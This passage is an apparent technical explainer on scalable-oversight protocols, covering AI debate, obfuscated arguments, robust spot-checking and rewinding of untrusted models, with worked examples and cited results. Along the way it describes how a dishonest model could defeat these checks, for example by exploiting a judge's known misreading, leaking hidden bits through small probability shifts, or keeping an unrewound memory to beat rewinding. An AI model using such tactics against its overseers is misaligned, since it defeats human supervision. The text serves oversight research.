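*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

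A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, and a debater who drops a point to start another loses. Having debaters state their answers at the start also matters, because it stops them from switching later. In a small test, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the dishonest debater had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if not.

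### Halving a disputed sum

The two provers are usually called Alice, who makes a claim, and Bob, who disputes it. Suppose Alice claims that the numbers 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6 and 1 add up to 37, when the correct sum is 36. In each round she has to split the disputed numbers into two halves and give a total for each, and Bob says which total is wrong.

| Round | Total in dispute | Alice's two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
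|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight numbers make 37 | First four make 18, last four make 19 | Last four |
| 2 | 7, 4, 6 and 1 make 19 | 7 and 4 make 11, the last two make 8 | Last two |
| 3 | 6 and 1 make 8 | The first is 6, the second is 2 | The second |

The judge looks up the last number, finds a 1, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the error in a different number, but she couldn't have removed it, because two correct halves never add up to a wrong total. If her total had been right, she could have answered truthfully in every round and won.

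The judge in this example checks three additions and looks up one number. With a million numbers, the debate takes 20 rounds, and the judge checks 20 additions but still looks up only one number. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to long simulations. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

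Bob has to know which half is wrong. That is easy for a short sum, but Irving and colleagues also consider counting the prime numbers below $2^n$. The judge only has to test whether one number is prime at the end, but the provers need the counts for whole ranges. The fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which for $n = 200$ is far more than any existing computer can do.

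### What debate can settle in principle

If the provers have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited power can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect players can settle this by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

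Irving and colleagues prove the general result by writing a debate as a formula. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after a series of statements $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

Alice can win the debate if she has an opening statement from which she can answer any reply Bob makes, round after round, until the judge rules for her. A debate with a single statement and no reply covers only NP, the problems whose solutions a judge can check alone. Each extra round appears to let debate cover more problems, and debates with polynomially many rounds cover exactly PSPACE.

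A single untrusted prover can also convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE, but the proof requires an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this proof no longer works when some steps consult an oracle, such as a person's judgment or a database. The debate result still holds in that case, which is the main theoretical reason for using two provers.

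### Doubly efficient debate

Real models have limited computing power, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for protocols in which an honest prover needs little more computation than solving the problem takes. The judge must need much less, and the dishonest prover may still have unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol, one model, Alice, writes out the entire computation, the other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $T$ steps, the honest side needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, and the number of human judgments doesn't depend on $T$. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because a wrong result requires at least one wrong step, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. The protocol also allows cross-examination,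 in which a participant questions a copy of one of the models that hasn't seen the rest of the debate.

Human judgments vary, so a second protocol has Alice state probabilities. Suppose she leaves a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning, claiming that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that study and rules for Alice only if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

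Small errors in many such probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a number $K$. If no probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result may change by at most $K$ points. The number of judgments grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves work only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$.

Even when $K$ is 1, the published protocol's formula requires a fixed 20 million or so judgments of the disputed step to measure the raters' opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point. A tighter proof might reduce this number a great deal, but at that precision the ordinary square-root rule still requires about 360,000 judgments when raters are evenly split. The result is better evidence that the number of judgments need not grow with the length of the argument than that a human panel could make that many.

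Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate after training, without a human judge, and trust Alice's answer if Bob finds no flaw. Both training and this later use require an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. A proof written out in full qualifies, as does a legal contract with a justification for each clause. The method does not cover conclusions that a model reached through reasoning that is too long to write down or that no person could follow.

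### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

For a problem that a circuit of $s$ logic gates can solve, each gate combining two bits into one, the number is at most

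$$\log_2(s) + 3.$$

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes $\log_2(s)$ bits for $s$ gates, and then three bits of Alice's transcript, which give the gate's output and its two inputs. For a billion gates this comes to about 33 bits, 30 of which are used only to identify the gate.

The judge can't manage with many fewer bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could end up looking at any of at most about $2^\ell$ different bits. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, $\ell$ must therefore be at least about $\log_2(n)$, or 20 bits for a question of a million bits.

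The number of bits such a question requires depends on the size of the circuit that judges the original debate. The paper's conclusion gives roughly 20 bits, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum. If the circuit has $n^3$ gates, the bound is 63 bits. This is still very little to read, and the paper shows that the bound grows only with the logarithm of $n$ for every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

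These figures leave out nearly all the work. Alice has to write a transcript with a billion entries, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes both have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of provers with limited computing power as an open problem.

The judge also has to read every bit correctly. A judge with a 1 per cent chance of misreading each bit has a 28 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 33 bits, and a single mistake can lead to the wrong gate. A computer can check a gate easily, but when a "bit" is someone's opinion on whether a study is flawed, an error rate of 1 per cent would be very good.

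### When neither prover can find the flaw

Bob can rebut a false sum because he can add up each half as quickly as Alice can, but he may not be able to rebut an argument that she has split less conveniently.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the candidates into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without revealing its factors. But nobody knows a practical way to find which range contains the factor. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a 99.9 per cent chance of disputing a true claim and losing. Alice may not know where the factor is either.

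If the judge let Bob win whenever he insisted that there was an error somewhere, Bob could also win when the number really is prime, because Alice would have no practical way to show that all 1,000 ranges are empty. In this example, Bob could win by presenting the quick test as his own argument. He can't do this when the only known way to refute a claim is to find the flaw in the argument for it.

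Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It arose unplanned in debates between people, which Michael and colleagues note were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. It undermines the idea that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, because Alice can produce the false argument quickly while Bob may need an impossible amount of computing to find the error. Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form Bob can check, but this excludes arguments that are too long to write out.

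### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

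For the 600-digit number, Bob can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent with exactly one range containing a factor, which would make Alice's main claim false. To show that one of the probabilities is clearly wrong, Alice would have to learn something about where the factor is.

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, even if they aren't close to it. This is much the same standard as outcome indistinguishability, with Alice as the auditor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can meet it with not much more computing power than Alice has.

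The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments. If the number were prime, he could again give each range a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each probability would be only 0.1 percentage points too low, which is too little for Alice to win on, but together they would still be consistent with the main claim being false. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the main claim.

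Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who claims that a long piece of code works. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug and still doubt that any particular test proves the code correct. The programmer can respond with enough overlapping tests that the code is probably right even if a few of them are uninformative. A mathematical proof usually has no such overlap, so an argument whose subclaims are the proof's individual steps is as unstable as the one about the 1,000 ranges.

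Alice needs only one stable argument whose subclaims she can settle. Without one, she loses even if her claim is true. The guarantee against false claims doesn't depend on stability, so a supervisor using this protocol risks rejecting good answers more than accepting bad ones.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability by how much each subclaim's probability could change given the answers to others. The proof needed a limit on changes to each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in a text dated July 2026.

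### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses, or picks one at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

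Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because he has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking from the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

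To measure sensitivity in general, Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight for which this is possible:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every such set } B.$$

Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and $\rho$ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, $\rho$ is 50, and for the argument about the 1,000 ranges it is 1,000.

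If Alice has to split her claim $d$ times before reaching something a person can judge, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. For three levels and a sensitivity $\rho$ of 4, this lower bound is 1 in 64. Running the debate about 190 times would expose a false claim with 95 per cent probability and require about 190 human judgments. If each split produced 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the last level would require about 970,000 judgments. But the number of runs needed rises quickly with depth, to about three million for ten levels.

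The new protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. First, its guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the older one holds only on average over many questions. Second, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and Li and colleagues expect this dependence to make training less stable.

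They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. If the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, and the final questions are all different, any method that is right at least 90 per cent of the time needs at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ judgments. With the numbers above, that is at least 51 judgments. Further savings would require knowing something about how people's judgments on different questions are related.

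### What a winning argument can convey besides the verdict

A prover can win honestly and still influence the judge on a matter that wasn't in dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Several sets of evidence might show that it is, and a prover could choose the one that also suggests the owner neglected its maintenance. The verdict would be correct, but the judge would also come to believe that the owner was negligent, which the opposing prover had no reason to challenge.

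Holland and colleagues study this in the doubly efficient protocol with stated probabilities. If Alice wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact, she can raise every probability slightly for "yes" or lower it for "no". Small enough shifts change her chance of winning by little more than a percentage point, but over many rounds they leave a detectable pattern in the transcript.

The information conveyed grows with the square of the shift times the number of rounds. In the theorem's most favourable case for Alice, the shift must be below 1/2,400. If we ignore an unknown constant, she would need roughly six million rounds to convey most of a single bit, so this channel is very slow. The choice of evidence in the bridge example could convey much more in far fewer statements, but Holland and colleagues don't measure that.

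A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over several recent rounds. By averaging over 100 rounds, he can prove a constant shift one tenth the size of the smallest he could prove from a single round. However, this gives the judge more to check, and it is proved to work only for shifts that always go in the same direction. A supervisor who uses a debate to settle one question should therefore be careful about drawing other conclusions from the transcript.

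### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees require one side to argue for the truth. Irving and colleagues let both models choose their answers, so neither has to lie, but both can choose the same wrong answer, in which case Bob would not object. Chen and colleagues find the assumption that one side is truthful particularly worrying, which is one reason they study protocols with a single prover.

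The two sides must also be roughly equal in ability, or a stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Doubly efficient debate allows a larger gap in computing power, but Bob must still be able to follow every step. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides. This makes them equally strong but also likely to share blind spots, which makes the other assumption harder to satisfy.

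Finally, the judge must be right about the small claim on which the debate ends. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the dispute narrows to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might still see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

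A judge with a low average error rate can still be fooled reliably, because the provers decide which small claim reaches it. In the sum of eight numbers, suppose the judge always misreads the final 1 as a 7. Alice can then claim a total of 42, answer truthfully about the other seven numbers, and win. Among a million numbers, one such misreading would hardly affect the judge's measured accuracy, but if Alice knew about it, she could win with a false total every time.

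## One untrusted model: spot checks and rewinding

Debate protects a supervisor only if one of the two models argues for the truth. A supervisor who can't count on that has to treat every model as a possible liar, including a second one brought in to check the first. The simplest version of this problem has one prover, Alice, and a weak verifier with no one to help it.

Adi Shamir proved that, without oracles, one untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. But the theorem doesn't relativize, which means that it fails when the prover and verifier can both query certain oracles. Human judgment enters a computation as an oracle, and Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute regards only relativizing results as relevant to AI safety.

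### Why a single prover needs a formula

In the debate over eight numbers, Alice claimed that 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6 and 1 add up to 37 instead of 36, and Bob pointed to the half that contained the error. Without Bob, the verifier could pick a half at random in each round, but it would then find the error only one time in eight, or about one time in a million with a million numbers.

The classical method, the sum-check protocol, combines the two halves instead of choosing between them. Suppose Alice says that the first four numbers add up to 18 and the last four to 19. The verifier picks a random number $r$, say 5, and replaces the eight numbers with four. Each new number is $1-r$ times a number from the first half plus $r$ times its counterpart in the second. The new list is 23, −12, 10 and −3, which adds up to 18, but Alice's totals imply that it should add up to $-4 \times 18 + 5 \times 19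 = 23$. The total she is committed to is still false, and the list is half as long. Her totals and the true ones give the same result for at most one value of $r$, so if the verifier chooses from a million values, her error disappears in any given round with a probability of at most one in a million.

After three rounds, one number is left, a mixture of all eight originals, and the verifier has to work it out without Alice's help. If a formula generates the originals, the verifier can put its random values into the formula. But if the originals are a person's answers to eight questions, the verifier has to ask all eight, and a longer computation might require millions of questions. A debate, by contrast, ends on one of the original questions, which a person can answer.

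### When every answer matters

For some computations, no other method would do better. Suppose a program collects the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the result. If the answers follow no pattern, a verifier that checks 9,999 of them can still get the result wrong, and one that checks 299 will miss a single false answer 97 per cent of the time.

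Chen and colleagues credit the general result to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved in 2025 that no interactive proof works efficiently for every computation with an oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that this holds even if the proof only has to resist provers with limited computing power, so cryptography doesn't remove the obstacle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites similar limits on long written proofs that the verifier reads in only a few places.

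### Checking a robust result

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. If Alice reports a false result for such a computation, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers behind it must be wrong. A verifier that checks $m$ of them at random then misses every wrong one with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is 4.95 per cent for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 299$. The same 299 checks are enough for 10,000 answers or 67 million, because a false result requires at least 101 wrong answers in the first case and more than 671,000 in the second. The number of checks needed to keep this probability below 5 per cent depends only on the robustness, and is 29 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2,995 for $\varepsilon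 = 0.001$.

Finding no errors in 299 checks shows only that fewer than about 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. The supervisor can trust the final result in this case because so few errors couldn't have changed it.

Alice could still answer every question truthfully and then miscount. But once her answers replace the oracle, the rest is an ordinary computation with a complete description, so classical proofs can check it.

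Later questions may also depend on earlier answers. If the first answer determines which 9,999 questions follow, a false first answer can misdirect the whole inquiry, even if every later answer is correct. Under the definition, this is only one wrong answer in 10,000, so the computation is robust only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.0001.

### Fixing the answers before the checks

Random checks work only if Alice has fixed all her answers before she learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise she can answer those 299 questions truthfully and put the false answers among the rest. She could fix her answers by sending the complete list first, but receiving 67 million answers may be more work than the verifier can do.

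In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, Alice instead sends a checksum, a string of symbols calculated from the whole list. It is long enough that any two lists within a certain number of changes of the correct one have different checksums. The method is secure however much computing power Alice has, but ruling out 671,000 changes takes a checksum of about 1.3 million symbols. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol doesn't need a checksum, because the input alone determines the correct list.

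A Merkle hash is much shorter. Alice computes a fingerprint of each answer, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which she sends. For 67 million answers, this takes 26 rounds of pairing. When the verifier later asks for one answer, she sends it with 26 neighbouring fingerprints, which together let the verifier recompute the final one. To change an answer undetected, she would have to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for a good hash function.

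The Merkle protocol's security therefore depends on an unproven assumption about what Alice can't compute, which is a concern when Alice is stronger than the people making the assumption. Guan and colleagues mention AI-generated results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute a standard hypothesis in complexity theory if correct. Another preprint uses them to attack a mathematical problem that much of today's encryption relies on. Both are reasons to prefer a protocol that needs no such assumption, although neither is an attack on hash functions.

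### An oracle that needs only one query

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. It uses the fact that two different polynomials of degree $k$ agree at no more than $k$ points.

Alice commits to a polynomial $G$ that encodes her questions and a polynomial $F$ that encodes the answers. If even one answer is false, $F$ differs from $O(G)$, the polynomial of correct answers, at almost every point. The verifier picks a random point $u$, asks Alice for $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and uses a single oracle query to check that

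$$F(u) = O(G(u)).$$

For a million questions and an oracle of degree 20, a false $F$ can pass at 20 million points at most, a negligible share if there are $2^{128}$ to choose from. The protocol relies on cryptography to stop Alice from changing her two polynomials and to check that the answers lead to the result.

However, a random point is almost never one of the original questions. Anyone can extend a database to a polynomial of this kind, but the polynomial's value at a new point generally depends on every entry, just as the last number in the sum-check example depended on all eight. Somebody the verifier trusts would have to compute that value from the whole database. The method seems hopeless for human judgment, since nobody can answer a question that is a numerical mixture of other questions.

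### Restoring a saved state

Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with rewinding, which means returning the model to an earlier state. A supervisor can do this to an AI model but not to a human witness. In their rewindable interactive proofs, the verifier saves the model's state once the model has worked out all its answers. It asks for one answer, restores the saved state and asks for another. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so each possible question has exactly one reply, as if the model had written out the whole list in advance. This holds however much computing power the model has.

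For example, the verifier might ask Alice for her answer to question 17, rewind her, and then ask for the number of yeses before and after that question. The rewind removes her record of the first answer, which she could otherwise use to choose two totals that fit it.

Spot checks would still miss some lies. Alice could give 10,000 correct answers and then add 2,000 to the running total at a single step, and a verifier that samples steps would probably never check that one. Robustness doesn't help, because it concerns the oracle's answers and not the arithmetic. The protocol therefore has Alice encode her whole record with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. Tests related to the sum-check can then expose even one false step by reading only a few places in the encoding.

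Finally, the verifier picks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ of the oracle questions at random, recovers them and Alice's answers from the encoded record, and asks the oracle the same questions. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this takes 180 queries. Guan and colleagues prove that a false result passes all the tests with probability at most 1/3, so three runs, with 540 queries in total, reduce the risk to under 4 per cent. The number of queries is $O(1/\varepsilon)$, however long the computation is.

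The table compares the protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\ell$ is the number of oracle answers, $n$ is the combined length of the input and output, $D$ is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and $d$ is the length of the longest chain of oracle questions that depend on one another.

| Protocol | Provers it resists | Oracle queries | Verifier's running time |
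|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, independent questions | All | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n + 1/\varepsilon + \varepsilon\ell D$ |
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | All | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d\,(n + 1/\varepsilon + \varepsilon\ell D)$ |
| Chen and colleagues, with a Merkle hash | Those with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n + 1/\varepsilon$ |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Those with limited computing power | 1 | $n$ |
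| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | All that the verifier can rewind | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n + 1/\varepsilon$, after reading the program once |

The term $\varepsilon\ell D$ can be very large. With 67 million answers, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a chain of 30 steps, it is about 20 million. The verifier could reduce it by acting as if $\varepsilon$ were smaller, but would then need more oracle queries. Rewinding removes the term without relying on cryptography.

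Theorists have long used two provers who can't communicate for a similar purpose, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues show that two such provers are in principle as powerful as one that can be rewound, but their method of converting a rewindable proof into a two-prover proof is very inefficient. If the rewindable proof asks 100 questions and has an error of 1/3, the two-prover version has an error of 99.3 per cent, and the verifier would have to repeat it about 165 times to bring the error back down to 1/3.

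Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the model has a memory that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write to a file or message another copy of itself could record each question, look it up after the restore, and again fit its replies to earlier questions. The verifier therefore has to control the whole machine, for example by running the model in a virtual machine and saving everything in it, including the source of any random numbers.

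The oracle could also serve as a memory. The theory treats it as a fixed function whose answers never depend on earlier queries, but a live website may log its visitors, and a person may remember what the model asked before.

### A test with 67 million answers

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier that sees only six pixels of an image, as Irving and colleagues did in their debate experiment. Their oracle takes six pixels and a candidate digit and returns whether the classifier chooses that digit. The program being verified queries the oracle about many random sets of six pixels from one image, then reports whether more than half of the answers favour the candidate.

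They increased the number of oracle answers from 256 to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) and set the probability of accepting a false result at about one in a trillion. The figures are medians over up to 50 images.

| Oracle answers | Verifier's queries | Time to run the program directly | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms |
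| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms |

The number of queries hardly changed because the robustness hardly changed. Median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so about 30 per cent of the answers could be wrong without affecting the result. Reaching the required certainty takes 77 random checks at a robustness of 0.31, but would take 2,828 at 0.01.

The verifier was faster than running the program directly only above about seven million answers. But the researchers had computed all the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took a fraction of a nanosecond. If each answer took a person one minute, 80 checks would take 80 minutes, while 67 million answers would take about 128 years of continuous work. The number of queries is therefore a better guide to the possible savings than the timings. The prover still needs every answer, and at the largest size it took about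 60 times as long as the program itself.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs as intended, but it is weak evidence that a supervisor would need it. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, anyone can estimate a majority by sampling about as many answers without a prover. A supervisor would need the protocol if the program processed the answers further or used them to choose later questions, but the test programs did neither. The researchers also selected images for which the 256-answer program had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how common robustness is, even among handwritten digits.

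A second experiment measured how much work rewinding saves the prover compared with cryptography, on a computation without an oracle. Guan and colleagues took Flock, an advanced proof system that uses hashes to commit the prover to its messages, and replaced the hashes with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting. They justify this setting on the grounds that a cheating prover gets only one attempt, in front of the verifier, whereas with Flock it can make any number of attempts in private.

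### Which real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that a few different answers would overturn isn't very meaningful. This is a good reason to want robust results, but many important questions don't have them.

Their own example is a long legal contract that fails if even one clause in 500 is bad, so changing the answer about that clause reverses the verdict. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken. The only evidence of an offence may be on one page. A mathematical proof with a single sign error has the same problem. In such cases, a few hundred checks can show that most of the parts are sound, but not that all of them are.

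Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to make results more robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Suppose a result depends on 100 judgments and the supervisor asks 101 people for each one. Even if every panel is unanimous, 51 false answers out of 10,100 can reverse one judgment, so the verifier needs about 590 checks. That is far fewer than 10,100, but asking only one person per question would take just 100 answers. Larger panels would barely change the number of checks, because reversing a majority always takes about half of one panel, or 1/200 of all the answers. So this kind of redundancy saves work only if the questions need panels anyway.

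The verifier also has to know how robust the computation is, which depends on the true answers. Suppose 4,990 of 10,000 true answers are yes, and Alice changes 11 others to report a majority of 5,001. A sample of 299 will miss all 11 about 72 per cent of the time. With a vote, the verifier can get some idea of the robustness from Alice's own tally. If yes doesn't have a true majority, a reported total of 5,200 means at least 200 of her answers are wrong, but a total of 5,001 could result from a single wrong answer. This may not be possible with a more complicated computation. Guan and colleagues could calculate the exact robustness of their test programs because they had every oracle answer.

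Even an honest model could fail the checks. The protocols let the prover query the oracle as often as it needs, but a model can't ask people 67 million questions, so it would have to predict most of their answers. The published protocols reject at the first mismatch, so if 99 per cent of the model's predictions are right, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 checks. A supervisor could allow a few mismatches if the computation is robust enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a rule that allows up to four mismatches in 100 checks would accept this model 99.7 per cent of the time and a false result at most 2.4 per cent of the time.

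The tasks most likely to satisfy the assumption are probably those that combine many judgments, none of them decisive, in a way too complicated to estimate from a small sample. For example, a model might sort 100,000 customer complaints by type and severity, feed the labels into a long statistical calculation and report which of ten factories has the worst defects. A few hundred wrong labels might not change the answer. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks satisfy their assumption to future experiments.

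They also leave open what to do when the supervisor can't describe the computation. All these protocols require a program that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. If a model proposes a treatment for a rare disease and nobody can say which questions would settle whether the treatment is good, the verifier has no list of questions to sample from.

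## What more checking effort buys

The protocols for a single untrusted model assume that a person's answers are correct, so extra checks can only make the protocols safer. Real reviewers misread times and get tired, and each extra check gives them another chance to reject a sound answer by mistake. Zhang and colleagues analyse the case where one fallible person questions one model about a fixed claim.

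The person first chooses two error targets: $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, and $\gamma$, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true one. They also set a round budget, the number of questions they have the time and attention to ask.

The reviewer keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the target limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, and rejects it at the first failed check or when the budget runs out. For example, if $\bar q$ is one half for every check, each pass doubles the score. If $\delta$ is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20, so the reviewer accepts after five passes.

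The limit has to allow for the reviewer's own mistakes. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least $c$, then

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

This assumes the worst, which is that every mistake lets the false claim pass.

The score resembles the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets everything on each check being passed, at odds that are no better than fair when the claim is false. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The probability of accepting a false claim is therefore at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers. The rounds need not be independent, but $\bar q$ must hold after any conversation the model could steer the reviewer into. A model could lower $c$ by giving accurate answers in a confusing layout, so a reviewer's average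 success rate with other models doesn't justify the figure.

### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

The table shows how the results change as a review includes more checks, assuming errors are independent. A false claim passes each check half the time if the person makes no mistakes. The third column is for a person who also overlooks one failed check in ten. The last column is for true claims, assuming the person handles each check correctly 98 per cent of the time.

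| Checks | False claims accepted, no mistakes | False claims accepted, with oversights | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.6% | 94% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 90% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 82% |

This reviewer can keep both error rates below 10 per cent by using four or five checks. No number of checks will keep both below 5 per cent, because limiting false acceptances to that level takes at least six checks and limiting false rejections to it allows at most two. For that, the reviewer would need better checks or a better way of carrying them out, such as a tool that displays the relevant records side by side.

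More effort per check also helps, but when total effort is fixed, a longer review leaves less for each check. In an illustrative model by Zhang and colleagues, raising total effort ninefold increased the longest review that met both targets from four checks to ten, while the shortest remained at two.

### When a random check is weak evidence

A check that exposes half of all false claims is unusually powerful. If the conference schedule from the first section has 20 requirements and one conflict that breaks only one of them, checking one requirement at random misses the conflict 95 per cent of the time. The organiser would need 59 random draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent, or 19 if no requirement is drawn twice, but checking all 20 once would find it for certain. Random checks save more work when every false claim breaks many requirements, as in the robust computations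 in the previous section.

Zhang and colleagues describe a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90 per cent of checks correctly. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach a 5 per cent target, far more than the 20 checks allowed in the example. The organiser might prefer to check entries that look suspicious, but the chance that those checks expose a conflict is unknown. If only one check in five is chosen at random, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks.

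### When splitting a review pays

Small checks are most useful when a person can't reliably check the whole claim at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices (grids of numbers). The reviewer can repeat the multiplication or use a shortcut that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The shortcut multiplies the original matrices and the claimed product by the same random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time.

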